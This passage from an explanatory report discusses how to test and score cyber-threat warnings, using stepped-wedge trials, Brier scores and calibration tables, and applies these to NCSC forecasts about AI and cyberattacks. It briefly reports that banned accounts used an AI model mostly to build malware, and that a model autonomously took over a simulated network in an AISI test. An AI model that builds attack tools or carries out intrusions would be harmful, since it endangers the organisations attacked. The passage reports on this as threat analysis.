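The notification trials showed that many owners fix a problem without any notice, so a sender needs a comparison group to measure a warning's effect. Few agencies would agree never to warn half of the people at risk. Health researchers deal with a similar problem by using a stepped wedge trial, in which groups start receiving an intervention at different times, in random order, until every group is covered (Hemming, 2015, *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*).

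Suppose an agency must phone 3,000 owners of a vulnerable gateway and can call 1,000 a week, in random order. At the end of the first week, a scan finds that 15% of the owners still waiting for a call have patched anyway. The agency calls 1,000 of the waiting owners in the second week, and by the end of it 34% of that group have patched, a rise of 19 percentage points. Over the same week, the share among the 1,000 still waiting rises from 15% to 24%, so the calls account for about ten of the 19 points. CISA could measure the effect of its ransomware notices in the same way by choosing the order of its calls at random.

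Queen Mary University of London's *What is a stepped-wedge cluster randomised trial?* notes that some researchers consider a stepped-wedge design fairer because everyone eventually benefits, while others object to withholding help from those at the end of the queue. The objection is weak when staff can't phone everyone in the same week, since somebody has to wait. It is much stronger when the agency could email everyone in a minute and attackers are already active. In that case, the agency should warn everyone at once and randomise only the wording.

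Warned organisations may also pass the notice on to others that are still waiting for it, which makes the effect look smaller. The agency can reduce this bias by randomising whole groups of organisations that talk to each other, such as all the hospitals in a region, but it then needs more organisations for the same precision.

### A trial of two notices

Suppose an agency sends a specific notice to 2,000 randomly chosen organisations and a general one to another 2,000. After two weeks, 36% of those with the specific notice have patched (720) and 30% of those with the general one (600). The difference is six points, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

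√(0.36 × 0.64 / 2,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 3 to 9 points. The specific notice was almost certainly better, though perhaps by only three points. With only 200 organisations in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −3 to 15, so the agency could not rule out that the specific notice was worse.

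The 120 extra patches matter only if they prevent break-ins. At the break-in rates in the earlier gateway example, 10% without the patch and 0.5% with it, they would prevent about 11 break-ins, reducing the total from about 143 to 132. Chance could easily produce a difference that size, and the agency would need about 31,000 organisations in each group to detect it reliably. Patching is therefore usually the best outcome it can measure.

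The trial also can't show how the notice affects people's responses to later notices. An alarming notice might raise the response rate by six points this month but lower it by more than that over the following year.

A repeated design could detect this. The agency would randomly split 4,000 organisations into two groups and keep them there for six months. One group would receive only notices about serious flaws, and the other would also receive notices about minor ones. In the seventh month, everyone would get the same important notice. If 36% of the first group patched and 31% of the second, the minor notices would have lowered patching by five points (with an interval of about 2 to 8), or about one-seventh of the response. In the earlier cost-loss example, eight minor warnings were worth sending unless they reduced the response by nearly a third, so on those figures the agency should keep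 sending them.

The agency could also send half of each group a short explanation whenever a threat it had warned about did not materialise. If the response to warnings declined less among those organisations, distrust after false alarms was probably part of the problem. If the explanations made no difference, habituation or lack of time would be a more likely cause. The analysis needs to include organisations that unsubscribe, because losing them is one of the effects the trial is meant to measure.

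### Scoring graded warnings

A trial measures how people respond to a warning, and a log can show whether the sender's ratings were accurate. In this invented log, an agency states the chance that attackers will try to exploit each flaw within 30 days.

| Warning about | Stated chance | Attacks within 30 days | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Mail server | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
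| Backup service | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Payroll software | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Web forum software | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Office printers | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Video-call software | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Building controls | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| File-transfer tool | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Database software | 20% | No | 0.04 |

Suppose the agency told people to act at once whenever it put the chance of an attack at 50% or more. Its urgent warnings then included three hits and two false alarms. The printer attack was a miss, because recipients got only a routine notice. The log must also include attacks that came with no notice, which are easy to leave out because nobody wrote anything at the time. If there were two such attacks, the agency gave an urgent warning before three of six attacks.

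Grouping the warnings by their stated chance gives a calibration table.

| Stated chance | Warnings | Followed by attacks | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Three warnings are far too few to prove that the agency is overconfident at the top of its scale, although it looks that way. Even if each warning had a true 90% chance of being right, at least one of the three would be a false alarm 27% of the time. Ten false alarms among 30 such warnings would be very hard to explain by chance. A national agency might need years to issue 30, whereas EPSS makes enough forecasts in a month for a good calibration table.

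The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reduces the log to one number:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, and lower is better. The squared errors for the ten warnings in the log add up to 2.13, so the score is 0.213. Attacks followed four of the warnings, and a forecaster who said 40% every time would have scored 0.24, so the agency's grades were slightly better than giving every warning the same probability. The false alarm about the backup service accounts for more than a third of the total error.

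A forecaster can get a low Brier score, which is a good one, without helping anyone decide which flaw to fix. If attackers exploit one flaw in 100, for example, a forecaster who says 1% every time scores 0.0099. The score should therefore always appear next to the score of a constant forecast. The Brier score also ignores attacks that nobody forecast, so it can't replace the list of missed attacks.

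A correct warning can look like a false alarm if people patch in time and prevent the break-in. The agency should therefore score its warnings against attempted attacks, because a patch rarely stops criminals from trying. It should also set the time limit and the evidence it will accept before it publishes the warning, or it will be tempted to interpret doubtful cases in its own favour.

### The probability words in NCSC forecasts

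The NCSC has published three sets of forecasts about AI and cyberattacks that can be scored in this way. It uses standard terms for likelihood, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) translates into approximate probability ranges.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
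| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts express probabilities in words because most intelligence doesn't come in numbers, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. They rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low to show how solid the evidence is and how easily the judgement could change. The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments gave probabilities without these confidence ratings.

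The wording of a warning can change before it reaches the public. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presented this as certain in its headline but as "likely" in its first sentence. On the official scale, "likely" could mean a probability as low as 55%.

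### Which forecasts can be checked

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead, in January 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. In autumn 2026 it published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028, alongside an annual review that gave judgements for the same period.

| Published | Forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
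|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Time is up, but nobody has isolated AI's contribution |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Time is up; probably did not happen |
| May 2025 | AI further shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation | Almost certain | Checkable from dated records |
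| May 2025 | To 2027, AI mainly improves existing techniques and does not create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Correct so far |
| May 2025 | Somebody develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Depends on whether a test counts |
| Autumn 2026 | AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
| Autumn 2026 | China and Russia routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Open, and "routinely" has no definition |

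The forecast of more attacks was stated confidently but is hard to check. The 2024 assessment proposed treating a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can also rise because of a war or a new criminal gang, so under that test almost any increase would seem to confirm the forecast.

The official incident counts don't settle whether warnings work either. The NCSC's 2025 review counted 204 nationally significant incidents, according to TechRound, and the next one counted 80. The two reviews probably did not count the same thing. In April 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the rate had held relatively steady, The Record reported. At 204 a year, the first seven months of the new reporting year alone would have produced about 119 incidents, more than the second review's total.

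The 2024 assessment may have been partly wrong about where AI would help. It expected capable criminal groups to gain most in reconnaissance and social engineering, and very little in writing malware. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was for attack tools such as malware, at 67.3% of accounts. However, the study covers only offenders that one company caught, and using AI for a task doesn't show how much it helped.

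The score for the forecast about fully automated attacks depends on what counts as developing one. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network in every run without human help. If that counts, the event happened, and the 30% forecast has a squared error of 0.49. If only real attacks count, the event has not clearly happened, because people still chose the targets and supervised the documented campaigns. The error would then be 0.09 if nothing changes before the deadline. The deadline is also unclear, since "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. Even if the event did happen, that one result does not discredit a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance.

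Five of the six key judgements in the NCSC's May 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly". Most of them predict the direction of an existing trend, so the NCSC would earn a good Brier score on them without telling readers much. The forecast about automation was riskier. A more useful forecast about attacks on infrastructure would read: "We put the chance at 85% that, by 31 December 2028, at least one ransomware attack on a British operator of critical infrastructure will use malware that calls on an AI model while it runs. We will publish our finding in March 2029."

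### Did the NCSC contradict itself in November?

On 3 November 2026, officials said experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, Martin reported. On 24 November, the agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. By that account, the rise had begun about two months before the officials' statement.

Both statements can be true, because the first was about newly found flaws and the second was about attacks that used old ones. A large rise in one kind of attack can also barely change the total. If AI-assisted attacks rose from 10 to 60 a month while all others stayed at 1,000, the total would rise by only about 5%.

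Timing probably also explains some of the difference. The figures in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) and the rest of the annual review stop at 31 August, just before the rise began, and incidents take time to report and investigate. Part of the rise may come from investigators getting better at spotting ARTEX.

Even so, the two statements could mislead, because anyone who read only the first might have thought there was still time to prepare. On the same day, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the official scale, so nobody can score the warning. The NCSC also shouldn't count the November rise as a successful forecast, because by its own account the rise began in September.

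A monthly table would prevent most of this confusion. It could give the number of incidents the NCSC handled, how many showed signs of AI tools, and how many involved a flaw less than 90 days old. With such a table, readers could have seen in early November whether either kind of attack was rising, and the agency could have marked the latest month as incomplete.
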